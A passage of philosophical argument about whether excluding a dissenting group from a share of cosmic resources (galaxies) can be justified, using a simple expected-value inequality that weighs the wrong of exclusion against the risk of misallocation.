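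This is a good answer when the feared harm is serious and falls on third parties. It doesn't work against the tradition that reveres Mercury, since leaving a planet alone hurts no one. It also doesn't justify every kind of exclusion, because the animals may need protection from the wilderness group's ships but not from its arguments. The others would have a much stronger defence if they withheld only the galaxies and let the group speak, vote and see the evidence against it.

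The wrong can be added to the earlier inequality. Suppose that keeping out a group that deserves its share is as bad, in itself, as losing a fraction *w* of that share. Waiting is then better when

*p* × (*kT* + *w*) < (1 − *p*) × *c*,

where *c* again compares the harm in a wrongly granted galaxy with the good in a rightly granted one. With *p* at 90 percent and *c* equal to 1, the others can't justify even a single day's exclusion if *w* is above about 11 percent.

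Someone who simply adds up lives will think *w* is close to zero, because an insult to a few million people matters little compared with the lives that 2 billion galaxies could support. Someone who thinks people have a right to take part in decisions about their common future may refuse to assign *w* a value.
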